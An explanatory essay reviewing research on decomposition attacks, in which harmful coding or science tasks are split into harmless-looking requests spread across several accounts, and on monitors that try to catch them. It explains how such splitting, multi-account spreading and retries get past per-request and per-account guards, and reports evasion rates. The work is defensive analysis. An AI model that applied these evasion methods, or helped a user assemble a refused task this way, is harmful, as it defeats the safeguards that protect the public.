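# Blocking LLM requests before they are answered: what a causal rule can observe and decide

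## The decision: what the service sees, and what it must choose

Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) as an online service screen incoming requests and refuse some of them. Most of their safeguards check one request or one conversation at a time, so they can miss a decomposition attack, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless, sends them separately, and combines the answers outside the service. A service can respond by storing past requests and refusing a new one if the combination seems to complete something dangerous. It has to decide before it sends the answer, because it can't take the answer back, and without knowing who will end up with which answers.

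*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Johns Hopkins University, models this decision formally and tests ten policies in that model. The main definitions here come from the preprint. It concludes that such rules cannot protect much without hurting ordinary users, but this conclusion depends a good deal on how the model is set up.

### Three accounts, three requests

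Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of working code, A, B and C, each of which programmers routinely request for ordinary jobs. The service answers a request for A from one account on Monday, for B from a second account on Tuesday, and for C from a third on Wednesday. One person may control all three accounts and now have everything the task needs, or three strangers may have gotten help with unrelated projects.

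A, B and C are *operations*, units of functionality that a harmful task needs and that an automatic test can check. The set $I_h$ contains the operations that task $h$ needs, here {A, B, C}, and $\mathrm{Cap}(x)$ contains those that a good answer to request $x$ supplies. The attacker succeeds once the answers it has received together supply every operation in $I_h$; a blocked request adds nothing. This counts as success even if the released code has bugs or does not fit together. Sun and colleagues use this definition in their theory so that a defence gets no credit for the model's own mistakes.

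By design, the example gives the service no grounds to refuse A. A task enters Sun and colleagues' catalogue only if the service refuses it when asked for it outright, the attacker's own weaker model cannot do it unaided, and each partial request should pass a classifier that sees it alone. The last condition makes refusing A on sight a mistake by definition. Real attackers may be clumsier and leave a giveaway in one of their requests, in which case a filter without memory would be enough. The model covers the hard cases but does not estimate how common they are.

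Attacks that split a harmful task into smaller requests can work, at least in the laboratory. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assembled fifty biology questions that safety-trained models mostly refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split them into smaller questions, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces, and the weaker model used those answers to get 45.3% of the original questions right. (The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of that 45.3%.) Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried two harmful tasks on nine models, in 1,080 runs. The attack worked 18.7% of the time when every step was in one prompt, 26% when the steps were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for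 some models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At least one case outside the laboratory is well documented. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation, disclosed by Anthropic, in which attackers used a coding agent against thirty targets while an external program gave it the work in small, innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Outsiders can't tell how often such attacks happen; *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) lists the lack of access to production logs among its limitations.

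A service with memory would link the requests in time to act on them. Wednesday's request for C looks the same as it would on any other day, and the service has a reason to hesitate only if it has a record of already supplying A and B. Managers of statistical databases have long known a version of this problem. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes databases that refuse a query if, together with the queries already answered, it would isolate too small a set of records. Tracking old queries takes computation, and people who collude can get around the limit. Both problems also apply to LLM services. User histories are also far more personal than a log of database queries, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* warns that storing and searching them raises questions of privacy, consent and retention.

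### The rule

Number the requests in order of arrival. Request $t$ has a body $x_t$, which is the text submitted to the model, and a group label $g_t$, which is the same for all requests that the service can link by account or metadata. The rule $\pi$ returns a decision $d_t$, either ALLOW or BLOCK:

$$d_t = \pi(x_1,\dots,x_t;\; g_1,\dots,g_t;\; d_1,\dots,d_{t-1};\; u)$$

The last input, $u$, is a random number that only the service knows. So on Wednesday the rule must decide what happens to the request for C based on three bodies, three different labels, its two earlier decisions and $u$.

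Such a rule is *causal* in the control theory sense, meaning that its output depends only on present and past input. This sense is unrelated to causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. A causal rule doesn't need any information about why people make their requests.

The rule is also *online* in the computer science sense, meaning that it must decide on each request as it arrives. An offline procedure could read the whole week's log and then choose the best request to refuse. On Monday, the online rule must allow or refuse A without knowing whether requests for B and C will follow. If it allows A, it cannot reverse that decision on Wednesday.

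*Stateful* means that the decision may depend on anything that happened before $t$. A stateless guard is the special case that uses only $x_t$. Real systems keep a digest of their history, such as a summary, a set of clusters, or a table of what they have sent out, rather than rereading all of it for each request.

The rule may be *randomised*, so that the same history can lead to different decisions depending on a random draw $u$. The service might draw $u$ for each request or once per *campaign*, meaning one complete run by an attacker against a chosen task or set of tasks. Even an attacker who knows the rule's full code does not know the value of $u$.

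The monitor that Brown and colleagues built to catch distributed attacks makes the same choice on simulated live traffic. For each incoming request, it looks up related earlier requests from other accounts and then returns allow or refuse. It uses somewhat more information than the formula above, since it also observes what the model's agents do and produce.

### What the rule may use, and what stays hidden

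Sun and colleagues deliberately assume a strong defender. The rule may store every request the service has ever received and compute for as long as it likes. It receives the group labels exactly as the service's own linking procedure produces them. The best-equipped version also receives $\mathrm{Cap}(x_t)$, a perfect account of which operations each request would supply, which no real classifier can offer. Any weaker monitor is a special case that uses only part of this. So if the ideal defender cannot reach some level of protection for a given burden on users, no real monitor working from the same record can.

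The rule still has no information about which requests will arrive later, who combines which answers, or what a request is for. For example, nothing marks Monday's request for A as a step in an attack or as somebody's homework.

That last gap matters most, and the example gives a short proof of it. Suppose that in one world a single person runs the three accounts and pools the answers, while in another the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. Everything the service records is the same in both worlds: bodies, labels, order, and the random number $u$. On Monday the rule has the same input in both, so it makes the same decision. On Tuesday its input is the same requests plus Monday's decision, which was also the same, so it again makes the same decision, and likewise on Wednesday. If the rule allows all three requests, the attacker in the first world has the complete task, but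 nobody in the second does. No rule can distinguish the two worlds, even one that blocks everything and so never lets the task succeed. Running the same text through a better classifier doesn't help, because anything the service computes from identical records will also be identical.

The proof is hard to fault. It shows that two explanations fit the same record, so a rule cannot be certain which is true, but it leaves open whether they are equally likely. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that repeated accounts, similar requests, timing and routing can make some requests look connected, and a rule can act on that evidence without being certain. How reliable the evidence is depends on how carefully the attacker hides the connections and on what ordinary traffic looks like. No theorem settles this, and neither do public data, because published collections of LLM conversations don't show who shares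 answers or which accounts belong to the same person.

### Accounts are not people

A *visible group* is a set of requests that the service can link and marks with one label. An *access coalition* is the party that can combine a set of released answers, whether one person or a team with a shared folder. The two don't always coincide, because a coalition's requests can be spread across several visible groups, and a visible group can contain requests from several coalitions. If they did, defence would be fairly easy, since the service could keep a list for each group and refuse the request that would complete a task.

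The labels often come from someone other than the provider. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, recommends but does not require that they send a stable identifier for each end user. For people who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID instead, so a visitor who returns three times without logging in may appear as three separate groups. Different users can also be grouped together. The *User tracking* page of OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, warns that requests without a user identifier share a single account-level identity, so a block triggered by one end user can affect everyone on the account.

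Suppose the service keeps a *ledger* for each visible group, a running record of the operations it has released to that group, and blocks any request that would complete {A, B, C} in one ledger. The visitor who asks for A, B and C in three sessions gets all of them, because each session has its own ledger with a single entry. But if three customers of a small app that sends no identifiers each ask for a different one of these operations, their requests share a ledger. The rule then refuses the last customer, who made one ordinary request and doesn't know the other two.

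Some users deliberately spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes proxy services that resell access to the company's models through large networks of fraudulent accounts, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The customers in those cases wanted answers in bulk to train rival models rather than to assemble a harmful task, but the accounts would work for either purpose.

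A fair amount of research explicitly assumes the easier situation, in which each user's activity stays under one account ID. Isak and Dressman keep one inventory of acquired capabilities per user ID and assume that the attacker does not spread activity over several accounts. The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues likewise gives the defender a stable account identifier for each user. Both designs should work against people who do not try to hide. Against people who do, their success depends on how reliably account IDs identify users, which a better detector would not change.

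### Counting the damage on both sides

To judge a rule, we need to know whom it stops, and we need to count two kinds of benign request separately. A *matched control* is a benign request for an operation that also appears in an attack, such as the request from the stranger who wanted A for their own project. A *background request* is a benign request that supplies no operation of any protected task, such as a question about a recipe or a request to shorten a cover letter. A monitor that understands requests well should have little trouble with background requests, but understanding does not help with matched controls because the attacker requests the same operations.

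Three measures follow.

- *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of protected tasks for which the attacker obtains every operation needed. If attackers go after four tasks and complete three, ASR is 3/4, or 75%.
- *Matched-control denial* (MCD) is the share of matched controls that the rule blocks. If 200 such requests arrive and the rule blocks 6, MCD is 3%.
- *Background block rate* (BBR) is the share of background requests that the rule blocks. With 20 blocked out of 10,000, BBR is 0.2%.

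Sun and colleagues call a rule admissible when MCD is at most 1% and BBR is at most 0.5%, so this rule fails on its matched controls. In their experiments, they also average ASR by family, a set of related tasks. If the three completed tasks above were near-copies from one family and the fourth was the only task in another, the family average would be 50%, because every task in the first family was completed and the one in the second was not.

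If we add the two benign groups together, the rule in the example blocks 26 of 10,200 requests, or about 0.25%. This low rate depends mostly on how much background traffic there is. In two of the test set-ups that Sun and colleagues used, matched controls made up 4.99% and 0.061% of benign traffic, a difference of a factor of 82. At the smaller share, a rule that blocks a quarter of all matched controls has a combined rate of only 0.0155%. They therefore report MCD on its own. This is the right way to count, because adding unrelated requests, such as requests for recipes, does not change who completes a task. A provider might still find 0.0155% acceptable, but MCD shows that the rule refuses a small group of people with legitimate work one time in four.

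Other researchers count differently, so their numbers do not carry over to this setting. To evaluate their live monitor, Brown and colleagues measure the fraction of benign conversations, drawn from general coding and web-chat traffic, that contain a refusal. They do not separately count refusals of benign users who want the same thing as the attacker. They also count a campaign as caught once the monitor denies any one harmful request, even if the attacker might have come back with another.

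Each wrong block denies a user an answer, and the harm adds up across users. Stopping the attack, however, requires withholding only one operation, because the attacker needs them all. Suppose the 200 matched controls consist of 20 requests for A, 80 for B and 100 for C. A rule that blocks all requests for A, and only those, reduces ASR for this task to zero at an MCD of 10%. Blocking all requests for C instead also reduces ASR to zero, but at an MCD of 50%. Neither rule distinguishes attackers from other users, so a fall in ASR alone is weak evidence that a monitor can do so. One also has to check whether the monitor blocks attack requests more often than matched controls.

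Blind blocking within the caps reduces an attacker's success rate very little. If the rule refuses each request for A, B or C independently with probability 1%, an attacker who tries each operation once succeeds with probability $0.99^3$, about 97%. At a refusal rate of 10%, ten times the cap on MCD, the figure drops to $0.9^3$, about 73%. But an attacker who can retry each blocked request once, with an independent draw, misses an operation only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The success rate is then back at 97%, while the rule still refuses one matched control in ten.

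## Deciding before the answer, and what reading it first would add

The rule defined above uses only requests, not the model's answers. A service could instead let the model write an answer, check it, and then decide whether to send it. The check would show what a request for C yields, which can be hard to tell from the request. But users would have to wait longer, and the check wouldn't show who else will use the answer.

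### Prefill, the first token and the wait

An LLM handles a request in two stages. During *prefill*, it processes the whole request and computes the internal numbers, called activations, that it needs to begin answering. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which usually takes longer than prefill. Many services stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as it is generated, so the wait that users notice most is the *time to first token*.

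Suppose prefill takes 0.4 seconds and generation takes 10. A guard that reads only the request can run alongside prefill. If it needs 0.3 seconds, it finishes before the first token and adds no delay. If it needs 0.6 seconds, the user waits an extra 0.2. A guard that must read the whole answer can't finish before 10.4 seconds, so the user sees nothing for at least that long. The service can avoid this wait by streaming the answer while the guard reads it, but if the guard raises an alarm after eight seconds, the user already has most of the text.

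Sun and colleagues give this as a practical reason to study rules that use requests alone. The drawback is real, but some services choose to accept it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two modes to customers who run models on its Bedrock platform. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default is synchronous mode, in which the guard holds back one or more chunks of the answer, scans them, and then sends them on. In asynchronous mode, each chunk goes to the user immediately while the guard scans in the background. If the guard finds inappropriate content, it blocks the chunks that follow, but the user may already have received some of that content. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information.

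Smaller chunks shorten each wait but require more checks. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, so an answer of 2,000 characters needs about 40 checks. Kong, which makes gateway software for traffic between applications and models, offers a similar setting, counted in tokens. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a small buffer allows quicker rejection but requires more calls to the guard. By default, Kong's policy checks only the input.

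Even synchronous mode releases the beginning of an answer before the end is generated. If the code for C becomes recognisable only in its last few lines, the user has most of it by the time the guard stops the answer. An incomplete function may be useless by itself, but the user can ask for the rest in a new session.

### Two services with identical logs

Waiting a long time for the answers would not help the service identify which accounts belong together, because the earlier argument about the three accounts holds for any causal rule and a log of any length.

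In the *pooled* world, one access coalition receives the answers to A, B and C, and in the *separate* world, three strangers receive them. The general version also requires people to react to a refusal in the same way in both worlds. If the attacker in the pooled world would rephrase a blocked request, the stranger in the separate world must send the same rephrased request.

The proof is by induction. For a given $u$, the first decision is the same in both worlds because its inputs are the same. If the first $t-1$ decisions agree, the users have had the same treatment and react the same way, so the requests and labels up to $t$ also agree. Every input to $\pi$ at time $t$ is then the same, so $d_t$ is too.

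This works for each value of $u$, and $u$ has the same distribution in both worlds, so a randomised rule is also equally likely to produce any given sequence of decisions in either world.

Let $p$ be the probability that the rule releases all three answers, and assume that no other request in the log supplies A, B or C. The attacker in the pooled world then completes the task with probability $p$, and nobody completes it in the separate world, but the logs have exactly the same distribution in both. Unless $p = 0$, a provider therefore cannot work out its attack success rate from its own log. A rule with $p = 0$ is safe in both worlds, but it always blocks at least one of the three operations, which in the separate world means refusing a user doing ordinary work.

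### Drafts, scores and activations

Before each decision, the service could compute some further signal $s_t$. It might be a draft answer, a classifier's score, the model's activations, or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. In general,

$$s_t = K_t(x_1,\dots,x_t;\; g_1,\dots,g_t;\; s_1,\dots,s_{t-1};\; d_1,\dots,d_{t-1};\; v_t)$$

where $K_t$ is the computation and $v_t$ is any fresh randomness it needs, for example to sample a draft. The rule may now use $s_1,\dots,s_t$ as well as the log. The only condition is that $K_t$ has no access to the facts about who shares answers, apart from whatever the log contains.

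The induction goes request by request. If both worlds use the same random draws $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the first signal is the same in both, and so is the first decision. If all signals and decisions before $t$ agree, then $s_t$ agrees, and therefore so does $d_t$. This is a case of the *data processing inequality* from information theory, by which processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. Ten drafts are therefore no better than one for telling the worlds apart, and neither summaries nor searches for similar old requests help. Even a service that kept training its model on incoming traffic would end up with the same model in both worlds, given the same random draws.

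Sun and colleagues add the corollary that any rule using such signals has an equivalent that uses only the log. The log-only rule can compute the signals itself and make the same decisions, so the two rules have the same ASR and MCD.

This is correct for an ideal defender with unlimited time. A real guard that must finish within 0.4 seconds can't spend ten seconds drafting an answer first, and a small classifier may misjudge a request whose draft answer would have made the right decision clear. So the corollary shows that answers add nothing for a defender that already has exact information about which operations each request would supply, but not how much they would help an ordinary guard that has to estimate this.

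Other evidence escapes the proof because it does not come from the log. Sun and colleagues name four kinds, for which one can imagine examples:

- *Identity*: reliable evidence that the three accounts have the same owner.
- *Provenance*: a record of where the answers went, such as three downloads into one shared workspace.
- *Execution traces*: records of what code does when it runs. A service that also hosts its customers' programs might find A, B and C in a single program.
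- *Trusted outcomes*: a dependable report of what happened afterwards, such as an investigation that finds the accounts worked together.

With any of these, the service's records could differ between the pooled world and the separate world, and the induction would no longer hold. How much a provider gains depends on whether attackers can avoid leaving this evidence. For example, someone who runs the code on their own computer leaves no execution trace with the service.

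### What an answer does reveal

Reading the answer can still change what the service delivers. In the model so far, an allowed request supplies every operation in $\mathrm{Cap}(x)$, but real answers sometimes fail. Sun and colleagues planned 2,149 partial requests for their test tasks and put each to the protected model once. Only 1,845 answers, about 86%, contained code that passed the tests for the operation. A ledger based on requests alone would list the operations in the other 14% as released, although the users got no working code. The rule might later refuse somebody because of those entries. A guard that reads answers could leave those operations out of the ledger. It could also edit an answer, for example by removing the code and keeping the explanation.

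Sun and colleagues accept that filtering of this kind lies outside their corollary, since it changes what ALLOW means. But a filter still can't distinguish the two worlds, because the draft answer to C is the same in both. Any change that makes the answer less useful to the attacker also makes it less useful to the stranger. Reading answers can keep the ledger accurate and make some refusals milder, but it can't limit refusals to the attacker.

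The service can get part of this benefit without delaying the answer by reading it after sending it. *THRD* (2026), a defence for conversations that turn harmful gradually, evaluates each answer once the user has it and uses the verdict at the next turn. In a single conversation, this would correct the record for A and B before the request for C arrives, but the service would still read the answer to C, which completes the task, only after sending it. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) instead makes the user wait. It runs three checks before the model starts and a fourth on the finished answer, which it can withhold.

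### TurnGate: finding the answer that completes the task

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a guard called TurnGate to catch that last answer. At each turn, it reads the conversation so far, the new question and the model's draft answer, then passes or blocks the draft. They argue that the same question can be harmless if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it answers in detail, so a monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish the two cases.

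They define the target precisely. For a harmful goal $g$, let $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1$ if the conversation, including the draft at turn $t$, contains enough information for a capable person to achieve $g$. (Here $x_t$ stands for all of that text, not only for the latest request.) The closing turn is the first at which this happens:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

If it never happens, $t^* = \infty$. Blocking after $t^*$ is too late. Blocking before $t^*$ stops the attack, but the conversation might still have been harmless at that point, so Shen and colleagues count it as a partial error. If one person asks for A, B and C in a single conversation, the ideal guard passes the first two answers and blocks the third.

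To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, twenty from each of 800 starting goals. An automated attacker chose its questions based on earlier answers, and an evaluator marked the closing turn. The harmless conversations used similar technical vocabulary for safe purposes. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the labelled turns and continued with reinforcement learning. The model was rewarded for passing drafts before the closing turn and blocking at it. It was penalised for misses and for blocks in harmless conversations, and the penalty for an early block was smaller the closer the block came to $t^*$.

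The results below come from conversations whose starting goals the team kept out of training. The last three columns divide the harmful conversations.

| Monitor | Reads answers | Harmless conversations passed | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at closing turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | yes | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, whole conversation | yes | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
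| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, questions only | no | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | yes | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | yes | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, far more than the others in the table, but about half of those blocks came early. Shen and colleagues give early blocks credit in proportion to how far the conversation had got, and their scores imply that the average early block came 46% of the way to the closing turn. Reinforcement learning reduced misses by 20.2 percentage points, but exact blocks rose by only 7.1 points and early blocks by 13.1. Most of the gain therefore came from blocking sooner, although Shen and colleagues attribute it to more accurate timing. TurnGate may often be recognising a suspicious kind of conversation rather than the answer that completes the task.

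The main results are also good evidence for training on labelled turns, but weak evidence for reading draft answers. GPT-5.2 missed far fewer attacks when it saw only the questions, but it also blocked twice as many harmless conversations. Qwen3-4B, used as a prompted monitor, missed fewer attacks when it read the answers (70.8% against 83.1%), but it also blocked more harmless conversations. The prompts differed as well, so neither comparison is a clean test. The natural comparison for TurnGate would be a trained monitor that saw only questions, which the main results don't include.

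TurnGate did worse against persistent attackers and on subjects it wasn't trained on. The attack success rate for an attacker that adapted to its decisions was 26% after one round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

TurnGate also blocked 16.6% of harmless conversations. This figure is not an MCD, because it counts conversations rather than requests, and the harmless users did not necessarily want the same operations as the attackers. Harmless users who did would probably be harder to tell apart from attackers. The monitor can't start until the draft exists, so users lose the benefit of streaming. Shen and colleagues call the added delay negligible because the monitor is small, which may be true of the monitor's own running time but doesn't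 account for the wait for the draft.

If the requests for A, B and C come from three accounts, TurnGate receives three conversations with one operation in each. No single conversation contains enough to complete the harmful task, so passing all three answers is correct under TurnGate's own definition. To do better, TurnGate would need a history that covers all three accounts, and the two-worlds argument would then apply to it.

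### Two guards built for production

Large providers use similar guards, though mainly against people who try to get forbidden content in one conversation. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

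In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair with an *exchange classifier*, because some harmful answers look harmless without the question. It checks the request first, then checks the answer together with the request, in batches of tokens as the model generates them. This increased the guard's compute by about 50%, so they then developed a two-stage design that uses less. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, scores every exchange during generation. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

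Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month as a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it scored requests without controlling what users received. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier alone would need. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers. These counts are small for comparing rates, but none of the attackers found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

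A probe that runs during generation has a small version of the online rule's problem because it must score the start of an answer before the rest exists. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may go on to something dangerous. If the training data label every token of the dangerous answer as harmful, the probe learns to give the shared opening an uncertain score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful, so scoring the opening as harmless adds little penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. When they test the probe on recorded attacks, they count an attack as stopped if the probe flags any part of the answer, even if the user has already received most of it. They note that this way of counting may understate how often attacks succeed.

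The 0.05% is a rate over all traffic, so it is a poor guide to the rate for the chemists and biologists whose questions come closest to the forbidden ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini can flag a request before the model starts to answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes while processing its input. This suits prefill, because the model has to compute those activations anyway. If the score is above a threshold, the service can intervene instead of continuing to generate. When the score is inconclusive, the service can use a full language model to check the request, though the user may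 have to wait. Doing this in 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, but the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks spread over several turns. The gap between the two false-alarm rates is partly deliberate. To set the threshold, they gave errors on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security requests a weight of 2. They reason that real attacks are very rare and that an occasional wrong flag on a security request is acceptable. The harmless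 security requests are not strictly matched controls, but 6.7% is far above the 1% that Sun and colleagues would allow. With this weighting, most of the risk of a wrong refusal falls on people who work in security or are trying to learn it.

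## A guard without memory, and the test used to compare the rules

A guard without memory decides from the current request alone, so another user who sends the same text as an attacker is as likely to be refused. To stop an attack split into harmless-looking requests, the guard must refuse at least one of those requests to everyone who words it similarly.

Guards without memory work well when one session contains the whole attack. Brown and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini monitor one agent session at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught nearly every attack that stayed within a session but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. The attacks it did catch in the second group suggest that some of the separate pieces still contained signs of an attack. Sun and colleagues built a test meant to remove such signs, and used it on two memoryless guards and several rules that keep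 a history.

### From 500 tasks to 91

The test began with 500 synthetic programming tasks on cybersecurity, which ran only in a local sandbox. Each task has an unauthorised goal and calls for a program with two to six output fields. Each field counts as one operation and has its own tests, and a further test checks the finished program. Sun and colleagues used nine tasks to develop their procedure and screened the other 491.

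Two commercial models refused all 491 goals when asked outright. The attacker's model, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without its refusal behaviour, then planned each task as a set of requests, one per operation. A task qualified if the attacker's model could not complete it alone, every answer from the service passed its tests, and the pieces worked together. Of the 491 tasks, 262 (53.4%) qualified, and the others failed because some of the code did not work.

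Because of this selection, ASR without any defence is 100%. For a task picked at random from the 491, the same attack would produce a working program only about half the time with no guard. The screening models and the protected service were all DeepSeek models, which Sun and colleagues accessed on July 30, 2026 using model names that can later refer to different models. Another provider's model might refuse more of the partial requests or write worse code, so fewer attacks would work. Programming tasks make success easy to check automatically, but the results may not carry over to fields such as chemistry, where an attacker pieces together explanations instead of code.

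The main cohort is the 91 tasks in which every operation had at least ten matched controls. These tasks fall into 82 families and contain 365 operations and 11,393 matched controls. Sun and colleagues used 30 families to train guards, 20 to let the attacker practise, 12 to set thresholds and 20 for the final evaluation. The headline results for practical guards on this cohort therefore rest on only 21 tasks, with 81 operations and 2,491 controls. These tasks resemble the ones used for training and thresholds, because the same broader construction patterns recur in all three groups.

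A separate cohort of 11 families tests whether the results carry over to less familiar tasks. It contains 23 tasks, 38 operations and 629 requests, none of which were used to train a guard, set a threshold or teach the attacker.

### Where the benign requests come from

Language models made the matched controls by rewriting the attacker's requests for benign settings, varying the language, the organisation and the tone. A rewrite counted only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request, which is good evidence that both requests are for the same operation. But no real user wrote any of the controls, and a single DeepSeek rewriting system produced 11,172 of the 11,393. Sun and colleagues also assigned one set of answers to an attacker who combines them and the rest to people who don't, rather than observing who combines answers.

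The 1.5 million background requests are closer to ordinary use. Of these, 1.2 million come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 150,000 each come from StackExchange and MS MARCO. Sun and colleagues kept requests from the two smaller sources only if three guard models all approved them. They did not screen the WildChat requests this way, and the main BBR figures are based on 720,000 requests from WildChat. *WildChat* (2024) reports that at least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages, though both flagged only 3.73%. If the sample resembles the whole collection, some of the blocks counted towards BBR are correct refusals.

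### Rotating the attacker's role

Suppose the attacker's plan contains one request for A and the test has ten matched controls for A. A guard could recognize the attacker's text by some quirk of how it was produced, and the test would then overstate how good the guard is. Sun and colleagues therefore run 64 rounds, each of which assigns one of the eleven texts to the attacker and the other ten to strangers. Each text is assigned to the attacker about equally often. The texts, their order, the group labels and the guard's scores stay the same from round to round, and only the recipient of each answer changes.

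This rotation enforces *role exchangeability*, the condition that nothing visible distinguishes an attacker's request from a matched control for the same operation. The justification is that an attacker can choose any wording that gets the code, including a stranger's. That seems right for a careful attacker, but a careless one may write in a recognisable way, and the rotation removes that clue from the test.

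To measure whether a rule singles out attackers, Sun and colleagues divide the share of attack requests it blocks, ATK, by the share of matched controls it blocks:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{ATK}}{\mathrm{MCD}}$$

If a guard blocks 3% of attack requests and 1% of controls, $\rho$ is 3. At $\rho = 1$, it blocks both at the same rate and so does not discriminate between them, but ASR still falls because the attacker needs every operation. To halve ASR for a task with four operations, a guard that blocks requests independently must block about 16% of attack requests. At an MCD of 1%, that requires a $\rho$ of about 16.

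But the rotation largely fixes this ratio in advance. Suppose a guard blocks two of the eleven texts for A. Over a full rotation, the attacker holds a blocked text 2/11 of the time, and the guard also blocks 2/11 of the strangers' texts on average. The two rates are equal for any single operation, however good the guard is, because its decisions don't depend on who holds each text.

Across several operations, $\rho$ can differ from 1 even though the guard can't recognise attackers. Suppose A has 10 controls and B has 50, and a guard blocks every request for A and none for B. It blocks half of the attacker's requests but only 10 of the 60 controls, so $\rho$ is 3. The ratio is above 1 only because fewer other people request A. $\rho$ can also differ slightly from 1 because 64 rounds don't always divide evenly among the texts.

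On the unseen families, Sun and colleagues varied the guards' thresholds and obtained 1,381 settings that blocked at least one control. The median ratio was 1.028, and half of the ratios lay between 0.980 and 1.070. They take this as evidence that the rules can't reliably pick out the attacker. The ratios show that the rotation worked, but they are weak evidence about real attackers, because the rotation would push the ratio towards 1 even if attackers usually wrote in a recognisable way. Comparing the attacker's original texts with the controls, before any rotation, gives better evidence.

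### Two guards at one attempt

Both memoryless guards score each request and block it if the score passes a threshold. Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds on the 12 calibration families, keeping MCD at or below 1% and BBR at or below 0.5%, and then fixed them. If a guard exceeded either cap on the evaluation families, they reported the excess and marked the rule as inadmissible. Adjusting the threshold at that stage would have fitted the guard to the tasks meant to test it.

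The first guard, the lexical rule, is a logistic regression that adds up weights for single words, pairs of adjacent words, and sequences of three to five characters in a text. The second is Granite Guardian, an IBM language model trained to detect risky text. It answers Yes or No to whether a text is risky, and the probabilities of the two answers are converted into a risk probability (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024, *Granite Guardian*). The test used this probability for general harm, with a threshold of about 0.915.

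The results are for an attacker who sends each request once. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Guard | Task families | ASR | MCD | BBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical rule | Main evaluation | 94.61% (91.15–97.62) | 1.320% | 0% |
| Lexical rule | Unseen | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | Main evaluation | 100% | 0% | 0.498% |
| Granite Guardian | Unseen | 99.01% (97.30–100) | 0.320% | 0.498% |

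Each interval comes from resampling groups of related tasks, with 19 groups in the main evaluation and 11 in the unseen cohort. The main evaluation's roughly 1.28 million decisions on matched controls came from replaying the same 2,491 texts 512 times, so treating each decision as independent would make the results look far more precise than they are.

On the main evaluation families, the lexical rule's rates correspond to about 34 blocked texts out of 2,572. About 33 of these were controls in a typical round, where the cap allows 24, so an excess of about nine texts made the rule inadmissible. The rule blocked about 1.37% of attack requests, and these tasks need 3.9 operations on average. Refusing requests at random at that rate would leave ASR at about $0.9863^{3.9}$, or 94.8%, almost exactly the observed figure, so the drop in ASR is not evidence that the rule can detect attacks. On the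 unseen families, no attack request or control scored high enough for the rule to block it.

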